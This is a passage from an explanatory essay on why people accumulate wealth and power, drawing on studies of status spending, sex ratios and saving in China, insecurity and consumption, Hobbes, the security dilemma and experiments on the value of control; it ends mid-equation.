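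People also used the platinum card where others could see it. Customers just above the platinum threshold made about 18 percent of their card transactions in restaurants, bars and similar places, compared with 11 percent for those just below it. Nearly half of those who paid with it in restaurants gave up discounts on another card they held. In an online experiment with 405 people, those who had first written about something that made them proud were less keen on luxury clothing. Bursztyn and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it fits Veblen's view that people compete partly to protect their self-respect.

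Each week a Dutch lottery picks a postcode at random and gives ticket holders there cash and a new BMW, which is easy for neighbours to notice. In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) found that these wins had substantial social effects. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by the economist Chris Blattman, having an immediate neighbour win raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by close to 7 percentage points. Because the winning postcodes were picked at random, the effect isn't simply a result of people who like cars living near each other.

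People may buy a car after a neighbour gets one out of envy, but also because the neighbour's car makes them think about replacing their own or teaches them something about cars. The winners themselves don't seem very eager to show off either, because the vast majority of those who won a BMW no longer had one six months later. In any case, a household that buys a car to keep up has less money to save.

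Gruber (2011), in *Keeping up with the Zhangs*, studied saving in surveys of about 31,000 urban Chinese households between 1993 and 1997. At a given household income, families in a city with 10 percent higher average income saved about 1.5 percentage points less of what they earned. Once he accounted for a household's income relative to its city's average, its absolute income made no clear difference to the share it saved. We would expect this if households in rich cities spend more to keep up, while those well above the local average already have the standing they want and can save.

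The same pattern could have other causes. Gruber lists several, including more restaurants and better roads in richer cities, imitation, and relatives who ask for help. He argues that differences in local prices and temporary swings in income don't explain the pattern, but his survey can't show whether status does.

Visible wealth can also attract requests, as it did among the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2019) found several norms about sharing income in Kenyan villages, from one that forbids accumulating wealth to one that makes saving easier. When people could hide their income from kin and neighbours, most villagers supported the norm that favours saving. People known to be wealthy may lose respect where their neighbours think they should have shared their money.

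### China's missing brides

China is the best-studied case in which competition may have raised saving. Without interference, about 106 boys are born for every 100 girls. Sex-selective abortion pushed that number above 120 by 2005, when males aged 25 or under outnumbered females by about 30 million. Meanwhile, household saving rose from 16 percent of disposable income in 1990 to 30 percent in 2007. Wei and Zhang (2011), in *The Competitive Saving Motive*, argue that parents were saving to make their sons more marriageable. They thought that marriage depends more on showing substantial wealth than on buying flashy goods.

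For many families this wealth is a house. Rural parents with a brick, stone or concrete house were less likely to have an unmarried adult son living with them than parents with a mud house. The quality of the house made no difference for daughters. In 26 villages in Guizhou, a groom's family saved as much as half its income in the year before the wedding. The wedding typically cost the groom's family more than eight times the average annual income per person.

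To test the idea, Wei and Zhang compared one-child families across 122 rural counties and 70 cities in 2002. They didn't rely on the difference between parents of sons and parents of daughters, because rural parents of a daughter may have to save more for their own old age. They asked instead whether parents of sons saved more where there were more boys per girl. The table shows the change in saving associated with a rise in the sex ratio from 1.05 to 1.14, roughly the increase in rural China between 1990 and 2007:

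| One-child families | All families | Without the highest and lowest 5% of savers |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, with a son | +12 points | +10 points |
| Rural, with a daughter | −2 (not significant) | −2 (not significant) |
| Urban, with a son | +14 points | +7 points |
| Urban, with a daughter | +17 points | +6 points |

These points come from a logarithmic measure of saving, so a 12-point rise would take a family from saving 30 percent of its income to saving about 38 percent.

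The rural results support the theory well. If places with many boys had more worried people or weaker welfare, parents of daughters should have saved more there too. Another possible explanation is that especially cautious parents both aborted girls and saved more. Wei and Zhang reply that the sex ratio among first-born children was close to normal, and therefore few of these only children were the result of sex-selective abortion.

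In the cities, though, parents of daughters responded about as strongly as parents of sons. Wei and Zhang suggest that competition raised the price of housing, which everybody needs, and they find that homes cost more where the sex ratio was higher. Parents may also have wanted to protect a daughter's bargaining power in her marriage. These explanations are plausible, but a theory that fits either response from parents of daughters is harder to test.

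Wei and Zhang conclude that the shortage of brides could account for about half of the rise in household saving. That estimate is less secure than the rural comparison. In their basic analysis of provinces over time, the sex ratio's increase of 0.09 would explain only about 2.5 points of the 14-point rise in saving. They get the larger figure by predicting sex ratios from local fines for unauthorised births and from the share of ethnic minorities, who faced looser birth limits. This method corrects for errors in the measured ratios, but it works only if these policies affected saving only through the sex ratio. The policies may well have affected saving in another way, since parents with fewer children have fewer people to support them in old age. However, adding local birth rates to the basic analysis did not weaken the link between sex ratios and saving.

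It is also debatable how much of this saving is about status. Much of the money goes on the house and the wedding, and families save less afterwards, so each family's effort eventually ends, although the amount it must save depends on what other families offer. A married son may also help protect his parents, because rural wives usually move to the husband's family and parents often rely on sons in old age. Wei and Zhang also found that people saved less in provinces with more secure jobs and wider social insurance, so caution mattered as well as competition.

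### Giving wealth away

People can also gain rank by giving away or destroying their wealth. At a potlatch, a ceremonial feast on the Northwest Coast of North America, the host gave blankets, canoes and other valuables to guests, who witnessed his claim to a title. Hosts sometimes destroyed valuable objects, and a rival might respond with a bigger feast. A host had to accumulate a great deal beforehand, but he might have fewer goods than his guests afterward.

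The theory of costly signalling explains why waste can be persuasive. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals can prove their quality with displays that weaker animals can't afford, and Alan Grafen later worked out the mathematics. Let $B$ be the benefit of being thought rich, and let $C_{rich}$ and $C_{poor}$ be what the same display costs a rich and a poor family in hardship. The display is reliable when

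$$C_{rich} < B < C_{poor}$$

If recognition is worth 50, and a feast costs a rich family 30 and a poor one 80, only the rich family gains by holding it. A feast that cost the poor family only 40 would not show that its host was rich, because poor families would gain by holding one too. For the same reason, displays have to grow as people get richer. Similarly, the platinum card lost some of its appeal to existing holders when more people could get one.

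Guests at a potlatch were expected to reciprocate later, so the host lost less than he seemed to. The anthropologist Wayne Suttles argued in 1960 that among the Coast Salish, exchanges of food and wealth between in-laws in different villages helped to even out local shortages. If so, a host who gave away his stores was also building up claims on other people's food, much as the Ju/'hoansi did with their gift partners.

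### Rank as protection against disaster

The anthropologist James Boone argued in 1998 that displays of status evolved partly because high rank improved the chance of surviving rare and unpredictable disasters that killed much of a population. In his account, giving resources away could display status just as wasting them could, because it showed that the giver could do without them. It also reinforced a rank that would benefit the giver later.

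A small calculation shows how a rare benefit could outweigh a constant cost. Suppose high-ranking families raise 5 percent fewer children in each generation because they spend so much on display. A disaster then wipes out 70 percent of low-ranking family lines but only 30 percent of high-ranking ones. If it strikes once in ten generations, the high-ranking families end up with about 40 percent more descendants than the others:

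$$0.95^{10} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 1.40$$

If it strikes once in twenty generations, they end up with about 16 percent fewer. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often such disasters happened and how much rank helped, and both are very hard to measure for prehistory.

Most of the evidence on status and reproduction comes from ordinary times. In the 33 societies reviewed earlier, status increased men's births more than their number of surviving children, which counts against Boone's argument if the same was true during disasters. But an anthropologist who spends two years in a village will probably not see a famine that happens once in two centuries.

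Historical records of famines could provide a better test. Researchers would need to compare families with equal stores of food but different ranks. If the high-ranking families survived more often, rank itself protected them, perhaps because others fed them first. If survival depended only on the stores, wealth protected them and rank merely came with it. Rich people from despised minorities would be especially informative, since they had wealth without standing.

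People's attitudes to risk are better evidence of what they want now than any of this. Hopkins (2012), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, models a contest in which people give up some of their wealth to compete for ranked rewards. If the lowest places are bad enough, people who expect to end up there will accept gambles that offer no gain on average, although they would normally dislike risk. Someone who saves for safety should avoid such a gamble, but a man who expects to stay unmarried loses little if it fails and gains a lot if it moves him up.

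Chinese families with sons seem to have taken more risks in regions with a greater surplus of men. In *The Competitive Saving Motive*, a later summary of their research, Wei and Zhang (2016) report that these families were more likely to start businesses and take risky jobs there. Simple caution would not predict this, but a family whose safe income is too low to live on might also gamble to survive. People who have plenty to live on but rank low among their neighbours are therefore more informative. In Hopkins's model they gamble too, and avoiding starvation can't be the reason.

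## Does feeling unsafe make people accumulate more?

In economic models, people save against risks whose size they know. Real people can't look up their own chance of losing a job or falling ill, so they go by how safe they feel, and two people in equal danger may feel very differently. If people accumulate for safety, they should accumulate more when frightened and less when reassured. Insurance and generous pensions do seem to reduce saving, but they change the actual risks as well as how safe people feel.

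### Living through hard times

Malmendier and Shen (2020), in *Scarred Consumption*, looked for lasting effects of unemployment in a survey that followed American households from 1999 to 2013. They calculated how much unemployment the head of each household had lived through, both in the surrounding economy and personally. Recent years counted for more than distant ones, but they left out the latest years so as not to confuse a memory with a current loss of income. They then estimated how a household's spending changed as this lifetime average got worse, allowing for its income, wealth and present employment. The table shows the effect of a typical difference in experience (one standard deviation):

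| More unemployment in the past | Yearly spending | Wealth ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| In the surrounding economy | down 1.7 to 1.8% (about $1,100) | up 0.7% ($1,400) |
| Personal | down 0.8 to 1.0% ($520 to $609) | up 1.1% ($2,300) |

These effects are modest, and the two columns are hard to reconcile. A household that spent $1,100 less every year on the same income would be about $11,000 richer after ten years, not $1,400. Perhaps people become less frugal as the memory fades, or perhaps they report their wealth too roughly for a survey to detect the rest. In a 2023 appendix, Malmendier and Shen find that unemployment in the surrounding economy has a statistically clear effect on wealth after six years but not after ten or twelve. The effect of personal unemployment is clear at all three intervals.

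Pessimism seems to be part of the reason. In a 2019 version of the paper, Malmendier and Shen used a separate survey of consumer attitudes and found that people at the 90th percentile of past unemployment were about 2 percentage points more likely than those at the 10th to expect their finances to get worse within a year. They were also about 7 points more likely to call it a bad time to buy things like furniture. Yet in the household survey, people with worse experiences did not go on to have clearly lower or less stable incomes than others in similar circumstances.

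A perfectly rational saver might even spend more after losing jobs. Suppose two workers earn the same today, but one has lost several jobs in the past. Losing a job usually means starting again on lower pay, so a worker who has caught up anyway probably has better long-term earning power and can afford to spend more. When Malmendier and Shen simulated rational workers, past unemployment did generally go with higher spending, after accounting for income and wealth. They reproduced the lower spending seen in real households by simulating people who judge their risk of losing a job mainly from their own past.

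If people learn this way, a recession should affect the young more, because it makes up a larger part of their lives. With weights that decline in a straight line, the last five years account for about 31 percent of a 30-year-old's experience but only 15 percent of a 65-year-old's. In one of Malmendier and Shen's examples, the lifetime average rose from 5.3 to 6.3 percent between 2007 and 2012 for someone who was 25 in 2007, and from 5.8 to 6.1 percent for someone who was 60. Their estimates from shopping records, which mostly cover groceries, imply that the younger person cut monthly spending by about 17 percent and the older one by 5 percent. The 17 percent may be too high, since their household survey implies that total spending fell by only about 5.5 percent for the same change in experience.

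These recessions were not randomly assigned, but the spending results compare the same households over time, so they can't simply reflect some people always being thriftier than others. This is fairly good evidence that feeling unsafe makes people spend less, and somewhat weaker evidence that it makes them richer.

### Empty shelves in March 2020

Fear can also take effect much faster. When Covid-19 spread through Europe and North America, some companies' toilet paper sales rose by up to 700 percent, according to the Max Planck Society's *Research links personality traits to toilet paper stockpiling*. Garbe, Rau and Toppe (2020), in *Influence of perceived threat of Covid-19 and HEXACO personality traits*, analysed an online survey of 996 people in 22 countries from the last full week of March 2020. People who felt more threatened by the virus stockpiled more, as did people who scored high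 on conscientiousness, a trait that includes planning ahead. Newswise adds that older people stockpiled more than younger ones, and Americans more than Europeans.

All the factors in the study together explained only 12 percent of the variation in stockpiling. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether fear made people stockpile or empty shelves made them afraid. Some people probably bought more toilet paper because they had stopped going to work or school and needed more at home, rather than to stockpile.

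Even shoppers who didn't fear the virus had a reason to buy toilet paper early, because other shoppers were afraid. Suppose running out would be ten times as bad as the cost and nuisance of storing an extra pack. Buying the pack is then worthwhile if the chance of finding the shelf empty next week exceeds one in ten. Each person who buys raises that chance for the rest, so a few frightened customers can give calm ones good reason to join in. As in an arms race, people stock up because of what others might do, but the buying ends sooner because a family with a year's supply has little reason to buy more.

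### Reminders of death

Psychologists have tried to create insecurity in the laboratory by making people think about their own deaths. The idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that people shield themselves from the thought of dying partly by clinging to the values of their culture. In a culture that admires wealth, a reminder of death should therefore make people want more wealth.

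In *Of Wealth and Death* (2000), Kasser and Sheldon had some participants write short essays about death and others write about a neutral topic. Those who wrote about death expected to be wealthier in 15 years and to spend more on pleasures such as clothes and entertainment. In a second study, people who had thought about death were greedier in a forest-management game and used up more of the forest.

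This may not be about safety in the ordinary sense. Money can't prevent death, so if wealth helps here, it probably does so by making people feel that their lives matter, which is closer to wanting respect than to storing food. Expecting to spend more on clothes also isn't accumulation. *Saving Can Save from Death Anxiety* is more relevant because its experiments tested whether reminders of death lead people to save instead of spend, and the paper reports that they do.

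More seriously, the basic method may not work. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat a classic 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. The original had found that Americans who reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. About half of the laboratories designed the repeat themselves, while the others followed a procedure developed with advice from some of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect.

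Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) report in their own account of the project that at least one of the original researchers had objected to the timing. The laboratories collected data from September 2016 to May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when Americans may have reacted unusually to essays about their country. But later work gives little support to the theory. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis under many different assumptions, in which most results counted against the effect. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) also used standard procedures, and its pooled results did not differ significantly from zero.

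None of these replications measured how much people wanted wealth, so they don't refute Kasser and Sheldon directly, but they do cast doubt on the kind of reminder of death that both wealth studies used. The Ernest Becker Foundation's *Tim Kasser* quotes Kasser on later studies in which engaging deeply with their own mortality, instead of thinking about it briefly, could make people less materialistic. Until somebody repeats the wealth experiments on a large scale, they are a poor basis for saying that fear of death makes people accumulate.

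### The price of a blanket

Other experiments made people feel more secure instead. Margaret Clark, Edward Lemay and colleagues asked 185 people to put a price on the blanket on their bed. Half had first recalled a time when they felt supported and cared for, and the other half had recalled a pleasant experience such as a very good restaurant meal. Time's *Do You Love Your Stuff Too Much?* reports that the first group gave an average price of $33.38 and the second $173.30.

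A fivefold difference from a few minutes of remembering is hard to believe. With about 92 people in each group, two owners who priced their blankets at $6,500 could produce the whole gap between the averages. Thinking about an expensive restaurant might also have led the second group to name higher prices.

The researchers' second experiment is more believable because it limited the prices people could name, which kept a few extreme answers from dominating the result. The researchers gave 98 students a university pen and asked at what price, between $0.25 and $9.75, they would sell it back. Students who had just seen words about close relationships, such as "hug", wanted $3.23 on average, while those who had seen cheerful words unrelated to relationships wanted $4.11. That difference, about a fifth, was smaller than in the first experiment.

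In the University of New Hampshire's *The More Secure You Feel, the Less You Value Your Stuff*, Lemay explains that possessions and loving relationships both provide "a sense of protection, insurance, and comfort", so people who have one need less of the other. The Ju/'hoansi, who relied on gift partners instead of stored goods, followed a similar principle. But the experiments measured attachment to things people already had, and someone who would sell a pen for 88 cents less may be just as keen as anyone to earn money. The explanation is plausible, and feeling loved may well slightly reduce people's attachment to their possessions, but two modest experiments can't establish that people who feel loved accumulate less.

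### When danger makes people spend

Some frightened people seem to save less. In Griskevicius, Ackerman and colleagues (2013), *When the Economy Falters, Do People Spend or Save?*, 168 people looked at pictures of either a recession, with foreclosure signs and unemployment lines, or meadows and hills. They then made 20 choices between money the next day and more money about a month later, such as $30 tomorrow or $41 in 33 days, and 20 choices between a sure sum and a gamble. They expected the researchers to pay out one of their choices, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

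The recession pictures had no overall effect on patience. They made people who said they had grown up relatively rich more willing to wait and less willing to gamble, a statistically significant shift. They seemed to have the opposite effect on people from poorer childhoods, but this just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07 for waiting and 0.054 for gambling). How well off people were at the time of the experiment made no such difference.

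In a second experiment with 61 students, reading an article about a recession made those who grew up richer slower to pull their arm towards logos such as Rolex and Gucci. This task is very different from deciding how much to save. A third experiment found a similar split between people with high and low levels of a stress marker in their urine.

Griskevicius and colleagues explain the split with life-history theory, which biologists use to study how organisms divide their resources between present and future. An animal that delays breeding may never breed if it lives where many die young. Children who grow up in harsh places may likewise learn to take what is available now, rather than wait for more, when conditions worsen.

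One doesn't need the evolutionary theory to see why this can be sensible. The $30 tomorrow is the better choice for anyone who thinks there is less than a 73 percent chance that the $41 will arrive and still be of use. The same logic applies to saving. In the earlier example of prudence, a person with an income of 100 now and either 50 or 150 later saved 11.2. Suppose now that their savings survive only with probability $q$, and that thieves or a failed bank take them otherwise. The best amount to save, $s$, then satisfies

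$$\frac{1}{100-s} = \frac{q}{2}\left(\frac{1}{50+s}+\frac{1}{150+s}\right)$$

With a 10 percent chance of loss, the person saves 7.0 instead of 11.2. Once the chance reaches 25 percent, they save nothing, although their income is as risky as before. The same equation applies if $q$ is their chance of living long enough to use the money and they have no heirs to provide for.

So danger to people's income is a reason to save more, while danger to their savings or their lives can be a reason to save less. This distinction answers the objection that frightened people sometimes spend, but it also makes the safety account easier to abuse, because someone who already knows whether people saved or spent can always pick the kind of danger that fits. To test the account fairly, researchers have to specify beforehand what people are afraid of losing.

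But doubt about the future doesn't explain the gambling. The experiment also offered a 54 percent chance of $50, which is worth $27 on average, less than the $30 people could have for sure. Taking that gamble makes sense mainly if $30 would be useless, perhaps because a $45 bill is due.

The childhood effect is also uncertain. Griskevicius and others reported a similar split in 2011, among 71 students who read about violence and death. *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards* describes three failed British attempts in 2017 to replicate that study. Dolan (2025), in *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking*, reports a larger attempt by Joe Gladstone, Meredith Lehman and Mallory Decker, who registered their predictions in advance and tested over 1,000 American adults. Reading about death did not change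 patience differently in people from poor and rich childhoods. It did affect their gambling differently, but by less than one choice in seven.

The larger sample was also older, averaging about 40, and the younger participants' results for patience were somewhat closer to the original pattern. These attempts used reminders of death, so the recession experiments could still be right. But those experiments rest on the same theory and use similar tasks, so it would be unwise to conclude from them that people who grew up poor respond to a crisis by spending.

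It is also unclear whether early scarcity makes people greedier. *Further tests of the scarcity and luxury hypotheses in dispositional greed* (Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2021) describes a large study of Chinese adolescents in which those from richer families were greedier, but only if they had no siblings.

### More chocolate than anyone could eat

People may also accumulate things without fear or rivalry, because they don't stop to ask how much they need. Christopher Hsee and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Overearning*. For five minutes, participants could relax to piano music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They then had five minutes to eat what they had earned, and they knew they couldn't take leftovers home.

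Some participants earned a chocolate for every 20 noises they listened to, and others earned one for every 120. The first group earned nearly 11 chocolates each on average and ate fewer than half of them. People worked about the same amount at either rate, which suggests that they stopped when they got tired rather than when they had enough. Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation. Participants earned less and were happier when the researchers prompted them to think about what would happen to the chocolates or limited how many they could earn.

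The extra chocolates couldn't protect anyone against a future shortage, and they probably wouldn't have impressed anyone. People also didn't seem to value having chocolates for its own sake, since a simple reminder put them off collecting more. A habit of gathering while one can would work well wherever the surplus keeps or neighbours will take it, so the habit may exist because it once kept people safe. Still, five minutes in a laboratory with little else to do is weak evidence of how people behave over a working life. If people do carry the habit into their careers, someone whose pay rises tenfold may keep working the same hours and become rich without having wanted a fortune.

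### Hoarding disorder

Psychiatrists diagnose hoarding disorder when people have persistent difficulty parting with possessions, whatever their value, and the resulting clutter makes their homes hard to live in. Postlethwaite, Kellett and Mataix-Cols (2019) combined earlier surveys in *Prevalence of Hoarding Disorder* and estimated that about 2.5 percent of people have the disorder.

Many people with hoarding disorder also acquire too much, but their main problem is discarding, so the disorder is weak evidence about why other people build up wealth. Someone can fill a house with old newspapers and have no savings. The University of New Hampshire's release suggests that the findings about felt security might help people who hoard, but the prices healthy volunteers put on pens and blankets provide little support for a treatment. People with the disorder often say they keep things in case they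 need them, much as a household might save for a bad year. But the household can spend its savings when the bad year comes, while someone with hoarding disorder may be unable to give up the things they kept even when the need arises.

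## Is power sought for safety or for its own sake?

People can also accumulate power, much as they accumulate grain, by building up more control over people and events than they currently need. A politician may collect favours she doesn't yet need, and a king may keep more soldiers than his present war requires. Thomas Hobbes, who counted riches, friends and reputation as kinds of power, gave the best-known safety-based explanation for this in *Leviathan* (1651).

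### Hobbes's argument

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes ascribes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He attributes this desire less to greed than to insecurity. Some people hope for greater pleasures, but even someone who would be content with moderate power "cannot assure the power and means to live well" without getting more.

Hobbes gives his reasoning in chapter 13, starting from the claim that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. So a farmer who has enough land but lives where there is no government can't be strong enough to ignore his neighbours. Some of them may want his land, and he can't tell which. If he waits to find out, he may lose everything in the first attack, so it is safer to subdue them while he can. A few neighbours also enjoy conquest and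 take more than their safety requires. If the farmer only defends his own fields while they grow stronger, he will eventually lose to them, so he has a reason to expand even though he never wanted more land.

This argument requires only a few people to love conquest, as long as nobody can tell who they are. It also requires that the farmer have no protector. If a court and a police force reliably defended his title, he could stay as he was, which is why Hobbes wanted a sovereign. Finally, the farmer's safety has to depend on how his power compares with that of his attackers. If a good wall kept out any number of them, he could build one and seek no more power.

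Hobbes's own starting point, that weak people can kill a strong one by joining together, exposes a weakness in the argument. A farmer who subdues three neighbours gives the rest a reason to join together against him, so more power might make him less safe. Foragers such as the Hadza avoid a race for power without rulers, partly because people can leave, but a farmer can't leave his fields so easily.

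Hobbes also didn't think that safety explains everything. He writes that once kings have secured their power through laws and wars, they develop new desires. Some want fame, and others want ease or flattery.

### The security dilemma

States don't get hungry, raise children or inherit a liking for full stores, so if they still accumulate power, the behaviour doesn't require an evolved appetite. The test is imperfect because the people who run states do have such appetites, and generals and arms makers may gain from a larger army whether or not it makes the country safer.

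The political scientist John Herz applied reasoning like Hobbes's to groups of every kind in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups with no higher authority over them acquire power to protect themselves from the power of others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins.

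Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts safety at home with safety between states. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and any such navy could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary argued that it would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin.

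The table shows the dilemma for two states, with A's payoff first. The order of the outcomes is Jervis's, and the numbers are invented:

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual disarmament, worth 4 to each, to being armed alone, worth 3, so neither wants to exploit the other. But if A thinks B will disarm with probability $p$, A can expect $4p$ from disarming and $3p + 2(1-p)$ from arming. Disarming is better only if $p$ is above two-thirds. If A is 60 percent sure that B will disarm, A arms, and B may reasonably do the same, which leaves both with 2 instead of 4.

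How sure A must be of B before disarming depends heavily on how bad it would be to be caught unarmed. If that outcome were worth −10 instead of 0, A would have to be more than 92 percent sure that B would disarm too. Jervis gives the example of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and couldn't wait, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states.

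If being armed alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, and A would do better by arming whether or not B armed. States in that position arm partly because they hope to exploit each other. An observer who saw only that both states had armed couldn't tell which game they were playing.

Leaders can also convince themselves that they need to compete. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. It concluded that Britain should build, since the worst outcome was for only Russia to have a railway. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

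A state may then need to protect what it acquired for protection. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years the army found a new region it had to guard to protect the gateways of India. "Those gateways are getting further and further away ..." he said.

Jervis argues that the dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. A state that builds a fortress shows that it wants to be safe without threatening anyone, because a fortress can't be used to invade another country. A tank division is more ambiguous because it could be used for either defence or attack.

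### How much power is enough?

Scholars who agree that states want safety still disagree about how much power it takes. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that a state should want enough power to keep its position but not much more, because other states will combine against one that becomes too strong. This view is known as defensive realism. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer also started from the premise that states have no protector, but he reached the opposite conclusion, known as offensive realism. He argued that no state can know how much power it will need in twenty years, so the safest course is to dominate its region if it gets the chance.

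Germany is probably the best evidence for Waltz's view. After defeating France in 1871, Bismarck sought no more territory in Europe and kept France isolated. His successors built a fleet that alarmed Britain, and by 1907 Britain had settled its main quarrels with both France and Russia. Germany had become stronger but less safe, and it went on to lose the First World War.

However, opposing coalitions often form late or not at all. Nobody stopped Prussia while it won three wars between 1864 and 1871. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that somebody else would contain Hitler. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no alliance formed to balance the United States, although it was far stronger than any other country.

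The United States is also Mearsheimer's best case. It spread across a continent, pushed European powers out of its neighbourhood, and has not had a serious military rival in the Americas for over a century. But it had weak neighbours and an ocean on either side. Mearsheimer counts four other modern attempts to dominate a region, by Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, and all four ended in defeat. He replies that aggression often succeeds, citing a count in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980. Most of those wars were not attempts to dominate a region, though, and a state can win a war and still be less safe afterwards.

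The historical record supports Waltz where several strong states are close together and can form alliances, as in Europe. Mearsheimer's advice looks better for a state whose rivals are weak or far away, but few states are in that position. Even a state that cares only about safety may therefore have good reason to stop accumulating power.

### Paying to keep a decision

Researchers can test whether people want control for its own sake by seeing whether they keep it when doing so lowers their earnings. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening paired students in Zurich and had each pair choose one of 36 cards. One student, in effect the boss, began with the right to choose, and the other was the subordinate. One card paid the boss 40 points, another paid the subordinate 40, a third paid each of them 10, and the rest paid nothing. The boss could first give the final choice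 to the subordinate. Both players could then spend points to improve their chance of learning which card was which.

In two versions of the game, the subordinate's favourite card still paid the boss 35 points. A boss who cared only about money should always have given up the choice, because the subordinate would search harder and the boss could save effort. Bosses gave it up only 35.5 percent of the time in the first version and 42.7 percent in the second. Those who did earned 30.4 percent more than those who kept it in the first version, and 44.5 percent more in the second.

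The bosses who gave up the choice may have differed in other ways from those who kept it. But the researchers had also asked the bosses how hard they expected the subordinate to search. Based on their answers, bosses who kept the choice would have earned more by giving it up in 68 percent of cases in the first version and 92 percent in the second. Practice helped somewhat, but when other students played 50 rounds with a larger reward for giving up the choice, bosses still kept it more than 40 percent of the time in the last 25 rounds.

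Being overruled seems to have bothered people. Some bosses let the subordinate choose, found their own best card, and then saw the subordinate pick a different one. These bosses were less likely to give up the choice in the next round, although they had earned as much from the subordinate's card as bosses who had found nothing. Fehr and colleagues think many bosses kept control to avoid this kind of regret.

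Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured more directly how much people value making a decision. Each boss first stated how hard the subordinate would have to search before the boss would hand over the choice, the point at which keeping the choice and giving it up should have been equally attractive. The researchers then turned each option into a lottery with the same chances and payoffs, and asked what each was worth. On average, people valued the lottery based on giving up the choice about 17 percent more. They had evidently wanted that much compensation for losing the decision itself.

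In both of these games, the person who decided also determined what somebody else earned. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) removed that element. Participants could win $20 by betting either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They had already estimated both chances, and if they had wanted only money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions. They did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings from these bets for control. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens and colleagues put this average at $0.62 to $1.19, but the most common amount was zero, and some people would pay to avoid control.

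These sums are too large to dismiss as carelessness. But the experiments measured whether people would keep control of a decision, not whether they wanted control over more and more decisions. They also don't rule out safety as the ultimate explanation. People may like deciding for themselves because ancestors who left their fate to others often came to harm.

### Freedom from others or power over them

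Somebody who wants to be the boss may want to give orders or may just not want to take them. In 2016, the psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues tried to separate these wishes in nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. People wanted power more when they experienced it as autonomy, meaning freedom from the influence of others, but not when they experienced it as influence over others. Gaining autonomy reduced their desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

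If people seek power for the freedom it brings, other kinds of freedom should partly replace it. *Power and Choice* proposes this substitution. In one of its experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, people imagined being a boss or an employee. Those who imagined being an employee were willing to go to more trouble to reach a shop with a wider choice of goods. Replacing power with choice in this way resembles replacing savings with insurance. The experiment is limited, though, because imagining a job for a few minutes is a weak substitute for having one.

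In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira and colleagues tested three possible reasons for valuing control in France and Japan: independence from others, power over them, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance mattered significantly in either country. This supports Lammers's finding that people don't desire power over others, but it also suggests that wanting to rely on oneself is not quite the same as wanting to escape other people's influence.

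*The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) found that many people pay for power over others. Two players each started with $12.30. One could spend up to $2 to be able to raise or lower the other's earnings, and the more she spent, the more she could change them. Her own earnings did not depend on the other player, so buying power couldn't make her safer or freer. About three-quarters of participants still bought it more than once: 28 percent never used it to reduce the other player's earnings, 10 percent never used it to increase them, and 37 percent did both.

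Wanting to help or harm someone would explain some of this, but participants often bought more power than they used. Many also spent as much to control worthless points as to control real money. It made no difference whether the other player would find out who had decided, so participants don't seem to have been after recognition. Gidseg concludes that people enjoyed having the options. But the experiment capped spending at $2, and some participants may also have bought power because they had little else to do.

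At least some people seem to like power over others for its own sake, though there is broader evidence that people want to control their own lives. Power over others may not bring that control. *Does influence beget autonomy?* combined several datasets and found that people with little autonomy also had little influence, but that people with a lot of influence did not have especially high autonomy. A manager with two hundred employees, for example, has to answer to many people. Someone who seeks high office in order to be free might therefore keep seeking more power without ever feeling free enough.

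### When rivalry removes the stopping point

A tenant who buys a house no longer has to fear the landlord, and a second house wouldn't protect her any further from him. Her desire for security has a stopping point because she doesn't need to own more than the landlord does. Two hostile states may have no such point. A simplified version of the arms race model that the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson published in 1939 shows when they don't.

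Suppose each of two rivals wants $g$ units of power to deal with ordinary dangers, plus $k$ units for every unit the other holds. If both end up with the same amount $x$, then

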